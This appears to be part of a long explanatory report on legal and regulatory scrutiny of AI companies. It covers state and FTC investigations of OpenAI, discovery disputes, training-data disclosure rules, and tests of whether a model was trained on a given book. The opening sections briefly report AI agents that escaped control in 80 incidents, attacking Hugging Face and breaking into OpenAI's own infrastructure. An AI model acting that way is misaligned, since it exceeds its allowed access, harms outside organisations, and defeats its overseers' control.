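Several states reacted faster than Congress. On 3 August, 15 of them demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

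California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The attorney general doesn't need a judge's approval to issue such a subpoena, but has to ask a court to enforce it if the company refuses or answers too narrowly. Officials generally have to keep what they receive confidential unless they use it in a court case, so a lawsuit can reveal things that an investigation can't. The public learned about the 80 losses of control from Bonta's complaint.

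*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. Some of this may have been ordinary bargaining, since only 47 days passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit, and large companies often take months to search their files and argue about the scope of a request. But the state also says that OpenAI wouldn't give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI had already reviewed its agents' activity and written to over 100 organisations, so it presumably had at least a rough list of incidents.

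*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If every lab has the problem, that is a good argument for rules that cover them all, but it doesn't answer the complaint about withheld records.

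The heading of the complaint lists civil penalties and court orders to end the danger, not the monetary damages that Barmann says the state wants. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum is $200,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. If each customer whom OpenAI misled counts as a violation, and there were a million, the maximum is $2.5 billion. A court order that sets conditions for testing could matter more than either sum.

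Bonta also has influence over OpenAI because he supervises charities in California, including the OpenAI Foundation, which he is suing along with the company. KQED notes that OpenAI's change to a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with him.

No court has ruled on California's claims. The state's latest public statement seems to be Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, in which he repeated that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days after being served to answer a complaint or ask the judge to dismiss it, so OpenAI's formal reply may come in December. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

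### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press (*FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The inquiry had reportedly been under way for months.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena. Curi (2026) broke the story for Axios in *Scoop*. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. Most of these details come from one anonymous source. OpenAI said it would "engage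 constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

The FTC has no general power to punish dangerous research, but it can act if a company told customers that it tested models in a secure environment when its own staff knew otherwise. A safety inquiry would cover marketing because the FTC needs the advertisements to prove what the company told customers.

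*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR. An evaluator may hold material that a company redacted from a published report, and a private confidentiality agreement does not exempt it from a federal demand. The FTC could therefore get some of that material from METR without asking the company. But this could lead companies to show evaluators less.

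By early December the FTC had apparently announced neither a case nor an end to the inquiry. Outsiders can infer little from this, because the agency keeps what it collects confidential and often closes inquiries quietly. In 2023 it sent OpenAI an earlier demand for information about ChatGPT's false statements and the security of users' data, and no public case seems to have followed.

### What a share offering adds

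A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Anyone can read it for free on the SEC's website.

In an amended S-1 filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The filing put the company's conclusion into a document with serious legal consequences, but it did not restore the evidence that Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment of the speed-up.

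If an S-1 contains a materially false or misleading statement, the company can owe money to people who bought the shares, even if it made the kind of honest mistake that SB 53 excuses. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a strong reason to question what the safety team wrote. US law protects many predictions by listed companies from lawsuits, but that protection does not cover predictions made in a first public offering, including those about future models.

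The main limitation of filings is that they only have to include what would matter to a reasonable investor. If an agent damages a small charity's website, the incident may cost a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars almost nothing, so the company might lawfully leave it out. In the risk sections, companies also often list everything that could go wrong without saying which of those things have already happened.

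An amended S-1 is most useful when compared with the previous version. Companies often change a passage because SEC staff questioned it in a comment letter, and the SEC publishes these letters after the offering. A new sentence about safety is worth tracing to its cause, such as an incident, an outside report or a question from the SEC.

A publicly traded company must also announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems and information. OpenAI wasn't publicly traded in 2026, so it had no such duty. If the rule had applied, the attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't have qualified by itself, although the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure might have.

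### Internal messages about shadow libraries

The most revealing documents about training data have come from private lawsuits. In discovery, each side requests documents on listed subjects, and the lawyers agree whose files to search. Either side can withhold legal advice but must list what it withholds. If they disagree, a judge decides, often a magistrate judge who handles such disputes for the trial judge.

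Authors sued Meta in 2023, and discovery produced messages about Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library, which is a website that distributes pirated books and papers. An engineer wrote that using a company laptop to download pirated files "doesn't feel right". Another document recorded that Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen after "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Staff also worried that press coverage of a pirated dataset could weaken Meta's position with regulators.

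The public can read these messages because Judge Vince Chhabria refused to keep them sealed. In January 2025 he wrote that Meta's request to seal them was designed "to avoid negative publicity" rather than to protect sensitive business information. Meta later won most of the case, so embarrassing messages do not determine whether copying was lawful.

The equivalent dispute at OpenAI concerns two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which authors who sued the company say contained books from LibGen. OpenAI deleted both in 2022, before the authors sued, and at first said it had done so because it had stopped using them. It later argued that its reasons were covered by legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice.

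Legal privilege protects a lawyer's advice but not the underlying facts, and a company can lose it by relying on the advice in its defence. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had kept changing its position, and that it could not claim to have acted in good faith while withholding the evidence of what it believed. She ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some from a Slack channel once named "excise-libgen". OpenAI said it would appeal, and the court docket will show whether the ruling stood.

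The reason for the deletion matters because a company that knew it was infringing can owe up to five times as much per book. The deletion may have been routine, since companies often delete old datasets. Or a lawyer may have told OpenAI to delete pirated books, which would have been sensible advice but would suggest that the company knew it had a problem.

Nearly three years after the New York Times sued OpenAI, much of the evidence is still secret. In October 2026 the Times and other news publishers filed a 76-page brief with redactions, and OpenAI filed its reply to a separate motion by the authors largely under seal, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Both filings concern requests for the judge to decide issues without a trial. Federal courts in New York apply a strong presumption of public access to documents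 filed with such requests, although the public has no general right to see documents that the parties merely exchange. This stage is therefore a good opportunity for a newspaper or researcher to ask the judge to unseal the filings.

### The order for ChatGPT logs

Discovery can also expose people uninvolved in the dispute. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. The news publishers wanted them as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

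Wang then ordered OpenAI in November to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy and that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. It offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers replied that they needed the whole sample, partly to test OpenAI's defences. A search for exact copies could also miss close paraphrases.

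District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He noted that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones the police tap in secret.

That is true, but few of those users can have imagined a newspaper's lawyers reading their conversations. Removing names doesn't always hide a person either, since someone who describes a rare illness, a small employer and a recent divorce may be easy to recognise. The order for the sample still seems reasonable, because only lawyers and experts bound by a court order may read it, and OpenAI's alternative would have let the company, as the defendant, choose the evidence. The earlier order is harder to defend, because it overrode the wishes of a huge number of people who had deliberately deleted conversations.

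### Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji worked as a researcher at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped gather the data its models were trained on. He left in August 2024, and that October he told the New York Times that he believed the company had broken copyright law. He also published an essay that month, which concluded that none of the four factors of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, seemed to favour ChatGPT. His main worry was that a chatbot competes with the websites it learned from, and he cited falling traffic at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. OpenAI said that its use of public data was fair and had long-standing legal support.

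Balaji was important to the litigation because of what his files might contain. He was an engineer, and his opinion on fair use had no legal authority. On 18 November 2024, lawyers for the Times named him in a court filing as one of at least a dozen people with relevant documents. In a related case brought by authors, OpenAI agreed to search his files for material on the concerns he had raised.

He died later that month, aged 26, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. In February 2025 the examiner and the police reported that they had found no evidence for any other conclusion. His parents dispute the finding and went to court for more of the city's records. The official findings do not connect his death to OpenAI or to the lawsuits, though there has been much speculation online.

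His documents stayed in the case after his death because the company keeps its employees' messages and files. But lawyers could never question him under oath about what the documents meant.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can also use discovery against their critics. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from non-profit status, and OpenAI countersued. In 2025 OpenAI used that case to subpoena at least seven non-profit groups, most of which had criticised its restructuring.

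Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home at dinner time. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI staff. He said Musk had nothing to do with Encode and accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI asked for the names of all the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He wrote that he would have said no if the company had only asked whether Musk funded him.

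Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case, and that this raised fair questions about who was behind it. He said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. But Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about funding, because if Musk was secretly paying for a campaign against the company, that would have been relevant to its claims against him. But a list of every journalist a group has talked to goes far beyond that question, and could help a company identify its whistleblowers. The requests also came while OpenAI was lobbying on SB 53. That doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, since lawyers often ask for much more than they expect to get, but the effect on a small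 group is similar whether or not it did. If a lawyer charges $600 an hour and spends 40 hours on a reply, the reply costs $24,000. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover his group after the subpoena became public.

Lawyers in a US federal case can issue a subpoena to an outsider without asking a judge first, so a subpoena may look more official than it is. The recipient usually has 14 days to object in writing, or until the deadline for producing the documents if that is sooner. A recipient who objects doesn't have to produce anything unless a judge orders it, but must not delete relevant documents in the meantime. It often helps to answer the reasonable part, such as a question about funding, and object to the rest. Campaign groups can also argue that the constitutional right of association protects their internal discussions and lists of supporters.

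## Reading a company's summary of its training data

California and the European Union now require AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, which authors and journalists can read without a subpoena. The summaries that frontier AI companies have published so far don't show whether a model was trained on a particular author's novel. At best, she can find out when the company collected its data and whether it trained on customers' conversations.

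### Finding a summary and judging it

A California summary usually covers all of a company's models on one page. Searching the company's website for "AB 2013" or "section 3111" should find it. An EU summary covers one model or a family of models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must post the summary clearly on its official website by the day of release, and alongside the model wherever the company distributes it.

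EU summaries are hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, found some only by accident, and OpenAI's were on a general help page about the AI Act. The quickest place to start is AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which links to the 80 summaries the group had found by early December 2026.

These questions help to separate an informative summary from an empty one:

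1. Which models does it cover, and what is its date?
2. Does it name a single dataset, website or licensor?
3. Does it say what the company did, or only what it "may" have done?
4. Could a competitor publish the same sentence without changing a word?
5. If a detail is missing, did the law ask for it?

### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public to use, whether or not they charge for it. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) sets no minimum size, so a two-person start-up has the same duty as OpenAI. The developer must post a summary of its training data before releasing a system and before each substantial modification. The duty also covers systems released since January 2022. The law counts testing and fine-tuning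 as training.

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems available only to a federal body, so a chatbot sold to both the Pentagon and the public is not exempt. The law also doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items that a summary must cover. The table compares them with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which describes all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words.

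| What the law asks for | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from third parties, users, trainers and researchers; no names |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand "human language and the world" |
| Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual material |
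| Whether any are under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be protected by copyright" |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed them | It partners with third parties to get access to some data |
| Whether they include personal information | Some "may" |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of customers, not individuals) | Some "may" |
| Any cleaning or processing, and why | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
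| When the developer collected them | Since about 2018, and still collecting |
| When it first used them | 2021 |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

Where the law uses the word "whether", it calls for a yes or no answer, and "may" is neither. The 2021 date of first use is also odd, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 by 2020. The date makes sense only if it refers to the later systems that the law covers.

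Anthropic's California summary is longer, but Johnston, founder of the Midas Project (the watchdog that complained about GPT-5.3-Codex), found little information in it. He points out in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the summary gives the size of the data as "billions of tokens". Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion tokens, so Anthropic's figure is probably too low by a factor of thousands. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for collection dates, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 didn't contain them.

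An AI detector classified Anthropic's entire text as machine-written. This would matter little if the text were accurate and specific, but when Johnston asked Claude to write a deliberately vague summary for an imaginary company, some of the phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's.

Johnston also complains that the summary leaves out the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned. Anthropic has a partial answer, because a separate notice on its website lists "physical texts" among the data it obtains from others. AB 2013 requires only that the documentation be on the developer's website, so the company could argue that the notice counts. A company's privacy pages are therefore worth searching as well as its official summary.

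AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" but, as Conventus Law notes, doesn't define "high-level". It also contains no penalty and names no enforcer. The attorney general could probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, but does not appear to have done so.

### The EU form

The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary from every provider of a general-purpose model, including those who give their models away. Providers must use the Commission's template. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), it has three sections:

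- General information: the provider, the model, the kinds of data and their approximate size.
- Data sources: public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data.
- Data processing: how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The template asks for much more detail about some sources than others. A provider must name large public datasets, but for commercially licensed material it need only say whether it used any and what kind. It must name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known. It reports size by ticking one of three boxes, and the top box for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens fall in the same box. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed precise figures, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission weakened the template.

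The provider must list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. If it scraped 5 million domains, it has to name 500,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so a small company that scraped the same sites would name only 1,000. A novelist's personal website would probably be on neither list.

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. If the provider of an older model can't recover some information without disproportionate effort, it must say so and explain why. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, apparently three days too late for the extension, and AIAL lists it among the models with no summary. Anthropic might reply that Opus 4.1 was only an update to a model already on sale. A provider that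 keeps training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

### How OpenAI and xAI filled it in

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) answer the same questions.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | xAI, Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Named sources | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages; no websites | None |
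| Dates of web crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Licensed material | "Other", with a general description of partnerships | Yes, text and images; no licensor named |
| Personal data | Filtered to reduce it; no amount given | The same |
| User data | Conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Conversations with Grok, subject to opt-outs |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | From "Grok" and unnamed internal models |

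Neither OpenAI nor xAI names a website it crawled. OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as academic repositories, legal resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". xAI lists nearly the same kinds, including region-specific portals, in nearly the same order. The two companies describe the languages in their data in identical words. Readers can't learn much about either company from a description that two rivals with different products share. In January, the law firm Goodwin (2026) had predicted that other developers would model their California summaries on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

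A list of categories is hard to defend, because the Commission asks for domain names in a footnote and gives "example.com" as the format. The companies have some excuse, since the Commission also describes the list of domains as being in "summarised narrative form".

xAI's answer on public datasets is the weakest in either document. In the box for naming large ones, it wrote that its data came from public sources on the internet. OpenAI at least names Common Crawl, though it doesn't specify which of the archive's many dated editions it used. With that information, a website owner could check whether her pages were in the edition, though not whether OpenAI had filtered them out.

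A literal answer can also mislead. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with the model, which had not been released yet. It ticked "Yes" on the next line, which covers users' interactions with its other products. Someone who read only the first answer would think that ChatGPT conversations were not used in training.

The dates also need careful reading. OpenAI gives a crawling period that begins in 2013, although it was founded in 2015 and told Californians that it started collecting data in about 2018. The early pages may have come from an archive that someone else collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy in the summary.

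On licensing, OpenAI ticked "Other", a box that xAI's copy of the form doesn't have. OpenAI may have done so because a deal with a publisher can cover both displaying articles in ChatGPT and training on archives. But a publisher still can't tell from this answer whether OpenAI paid anyone for training material.

### Grades and enforcement

AIAL grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

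| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 (Pleias) | A | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |

The top two summaries show that the form can produce a good one, but their developers set out to use open data, so they had little to hide from competitors or copyright owners. The lower grades are less reliable as a ranking. Grok 4.5 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on usefulness although xAI named no dataset, so AIAL's notes are a better guide than the letter grades.

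General openness doesn't guarantee that a company complies with a particular law. IBM scored very high on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but AIAL could not find the required summary for four of IBM's Granite models. IBM may have published the information in another form, and AIAL calls its list of 46 missing summaries preliminary.

The index can score companies generously on this subject. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic the full point for disclosing how it acquires data, based on a passage listing broad categories such as public web pages, data from third parties and data from users who had opted in. The passage describes how Anthropic gets its data but doesn't identify whose data it is.

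Most large companies published no summary until around the time the Commission gained the power to fine them. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported researchers' finding that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not produced one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before the Commission could issue fines. By 7 August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had reported many new summaries, but none that named the websites crawled.

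Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies, including some that had published no summary, had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission can fine a company just for ignoring repeated requests, but it doesn't appear to have fined any company over a summary yet.

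The AI Office also has an online complaint tool. A useful complaint would identify the model, the box on the form and the missing item, such as the domain names. The office checks whether a company filled in the form properly, but it won't investigate whether the company used a particular work.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists its three constitutional claims, which concern trade secrets, compelled speech and vagueness.

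The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI says details of its datasets are valuable because competitors don't know them. It has staff sign confidentiality agreements and tells only those who need access where the datasets are stored.

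xAI argues that the First Amendment bars the state from forcing it to speak. Its third claim is that the law is too vague to follow. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, xAI asks whether it may list "the Internet" as a source or must name sites such as the Library of Congress. That is a fair question, since the law doesn't specify how precisely a company must identify its sources.

California can reasonably argue that a high-level summary need not reveal trade secrets. As for free speech, US courts often let states require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, as on a food label. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's purpose in similar terms, as helping people make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use. But while demanding less detail makes the law easier to defend in court, it also makes it harder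 for the state to object to summaries as thin as OpenAI's.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land, he accepted that xAI could sue, because the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it, but found its trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI therefore has to describe its secrets in some detail to show that the law would expose them, though it could ask to do so under seal.

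The ruling was closer than its outcome suggests. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win the case, but a company normally has to show that it will probably win before a judge suspends a law. Bernal has not finally decided whether AB 2013 is constitutional, so AI Law Wiki goes too far in describing the decision as upholding the law.

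xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 22 July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems. A separate coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups also supported California that day. The appeal was still pending in late October, according to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. Bernal's appears to be the only ruling on the law so far, and AB 2013 stays in force in the meantime.

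### Summaries or lists of works

Even a summary that fully complied with EU rules would not list individual works. Copyright owners want such a list because they need to know whether a company used their work before they can ask for payment or decide whether to sue. A list of domains helps a newspaper more than a novelist, whose book may have entered the training data through a pirate site she has never heard of.

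Companies object that a full list would reveal how they choose their data, which competitors could copy. It could also help someone plant false or malicious text on the sites the next model will learn from. The Commission decided that listing works would go beyond the "summary" the AI Act requires.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for storage. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens of web text, at 1,000 tokens a page, would have learned from 10 billion pages. A list of their addresses, at 100 characters each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Finding out who owns each page would be far more expensive, because copyright needs no registration and one page may contain the work of several people. Books are easier, since most have a title, an author and an ISBN.

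Orr doubts that longer lists would be enough, because they wouldn't show why a company chose its data or how its crawler selected pages. He cites research suggesting that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English. This matters a great deal to someone studying bias, but less to an author seeking a licence fee, who mostly needs to know whether her book is in the data.

Letting copyright owners ask about their own works avoids most of the secrecy problem, because each owner learns little about the rest of the data. The Commission already recommends a limited version, in which an owner asks whether a company scraped protected works from a particular domain, but the company does not have to answer.

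The TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena AI companies for training records without first suing. An owner who believed in good faith that a company had trained on their work could request the subpoena from the clerk of a US federal court. The company would have to hand over copies of the works it used or records that identify them. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the company proved otherwise.

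That presumption gives companies a strong reason to keep good records. But an owner must suspect a particular company before asking, and a photographer with 20,000 pictures may not know which company to suspect. Congress doesn't appear to have voted on the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The California Legislature considered something similar in *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025). An early draft would have let copyright owners sue a developer that refused to give them a list of their works in its training data. The bill stalled in the state Senate in 2025. Unless both houses passed it by the end of August 2026, its supporters will have to introduce a new one.

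## Testing a model for a particular work

If a company's training-data summary doesn't tell a novelist whether her book was used, she can look for signs of it in the model. Only text extracted from the model and markers planted in the book come close to proof, and she has to plant a marker before she publishes. The other methods can help her decide whether to look further, but they are often wrong.

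### Searching known datasets

The quickest check is to search for the title in two pirated collections, Books3 and LibGen, using search pages that The Atlantic magazine has put online. Books3 holds nearly 200,000 books, and Meta used it to train its Llama models. It came out in 2020, so a novel from 2022 can't be in it but may well be in LibGen.

A match shows only that a company could have got the book from that collection. Companies may download only part of a collection or remove books before training. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI's models on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media and found all of them in LibGen, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI took them from there. Internal messages, such as those that book authors obtained from Meta in discovery, are much better evidence. The lack of a match also proves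 little, because a company may have bought and scanned a printed copy.

Searching for a sentence from a work can find copies that a title search misses. Infini-gram, an indexing tool, finds exact wording of any length in very large collections of text, but someone must have the text to index it. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit, has published the training data of its OLMo 2 models, and *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used infini-gram to search all of it. Finding a long passage from a work in that data is close to proof that the work was used to train OLMo 2. No frontier AI company lets outsiders search its training data like this.

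It is best to search for a long and unusual sentence, because shorter phrases from a work can appear in training data that doesn't include the work itself. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) looked at Wikipedia articles that the makers of the Pile, a public training dataset, had held back. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in those articles still appeared in the training data.

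### Quiz tests

A chatbot's good summary of a book is poor evidence that the model was trained on it, because the model may have learned the plot from reviews or Wikipedia. Many people still start by asking for one. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* to authors who used such summaries as evidence against OpenAI.

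A better quiz, DE-COP, tests wording instead of plot. The tester takes a paragraph, adds three paraphrases, and asks the model which of the four is the original. Rosenblat and colleagues had another AI model write the paraphrases. They repeated each question with the four passages in all 24 orders, because models tend to favour certain answer positions. A model that picks the original in 18 of the 24 has a guess rate of 75%, compared with 25% by chance.

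But 75% doesn't mean that the model has seen the paragraph. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, picked the original 78% of the time even for books published after its training data ended, presumably because it could tell human writing from a machine's paraphrase. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo picked it 31% of the time. It is more useful to check whether a model does better on books that could have been in its training data than on books that couldn't.

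Rosenblat and colleagues compared 19 older books with five newer ones. They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen older book has a higher guess rate than a randomly chosen newer one. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would produce, and 1 means every older book has a higher guess rate than every newer one. On text behind O'Reilly's paywall, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.82, so the older book had the higher guess rate in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs.

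The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, because there were only five newer books. GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ended in the same month, scored 0.56. This suggests that the books' age alone doesn't explain the result, although smaller models also tend to memorise less. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, runs the publisher, and its foundation paid for part of the work. The researchers disclose both facts.

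The result makes it plausible that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on some of the paywalled books, but it doesn't show which ones. Older books have also had more time to be quoted online. The quiz will become less useful as models improve. Rosenblat and colleagues expect that it could stop working on single paragraphs once a model recognises more than 96% of original passages it wasn't trained on.

A novelist who wants to try the quiz needs similar text that the model can't have seen, such as unpublished chapters of her next book. She should first check that the company won't train on what she types in, or the chapters may end up in the next model's training data.

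### Membership inference

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to work out whether a particular text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied it as a privacy problem, for example when a company trains a model on hospital records. This is why researchers still call the tests "attacks".

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The simplest test takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each actual token in the text, and averages them:

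average log-probability = [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)] ÷ N

The result is zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means the text was more predictable to the model. Training on a text makes it more predictable, but so do clichés and simple vocabulary. A clichéd novel that was not in the training data may therefore score higher than an original one that was.

Min-K%, a scoring rule from 2023, averages only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The idea is that unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model rates as very unlikely, while text from the training data contains fewer of them. Here are two invented ten-token sentences, with K set to 20:

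| | Token probabilities | Average log-probability | Min-20% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | Eight of 0.8, two of 0.05 | −0.78 | log 0.05 ≈ −3.00 |
| Sentence B | Eight of 0.5, two of 0.3 | −0.80 | log 0.3 ≈ −1.20 |

The averages are almost the same, but the Min-20% scores are far apart. If the tester counts any score above −2 as a sign of training, only sentence B shows one.

### True and false positives

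Loosening that threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The first is the share of used works that the test flags, and the second is the share of unused works that it wrongly flags.

If a company trained on 100 of a publisher's 1,000 books, a test with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 60 of the used books and 45 of the 900 unused ones. Of the 105 flagged books, 45 would be flagged wrongly. If the company had used only ten of the books, the same test would flag six of them and about 50 unused ones, so nearly nine in ten flagged books would be flagged wrongly. A 5% false positive rate therefore doesn't mean that a flagged book has a 95% chance of having been used.

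### How well the tests work

The rates in that example are optimistic. Some early papers reported an AUC of around 0.8 for membership inference, but they mostly compared old texts with texts written after the model's training. Such a test may detect only when a text was written. A 2023 article about a storm differs from a 2016 one, whether or not the model was trained on either.

Duan and colleagues removed most of this problem by taking used and unused texts from the same sources. They ran five tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 for nearly every kind of text. On Wikipedia, Min-K% scored 0.517 with the largest model. They attribute the low scores to huge training sets, which a model usually trains on only about once, and to the wording that used and unused texts share. They also found that changing a few words in a used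 text could make the tests classify it as unused, so testing a slightly different edition could miss that the work was used.

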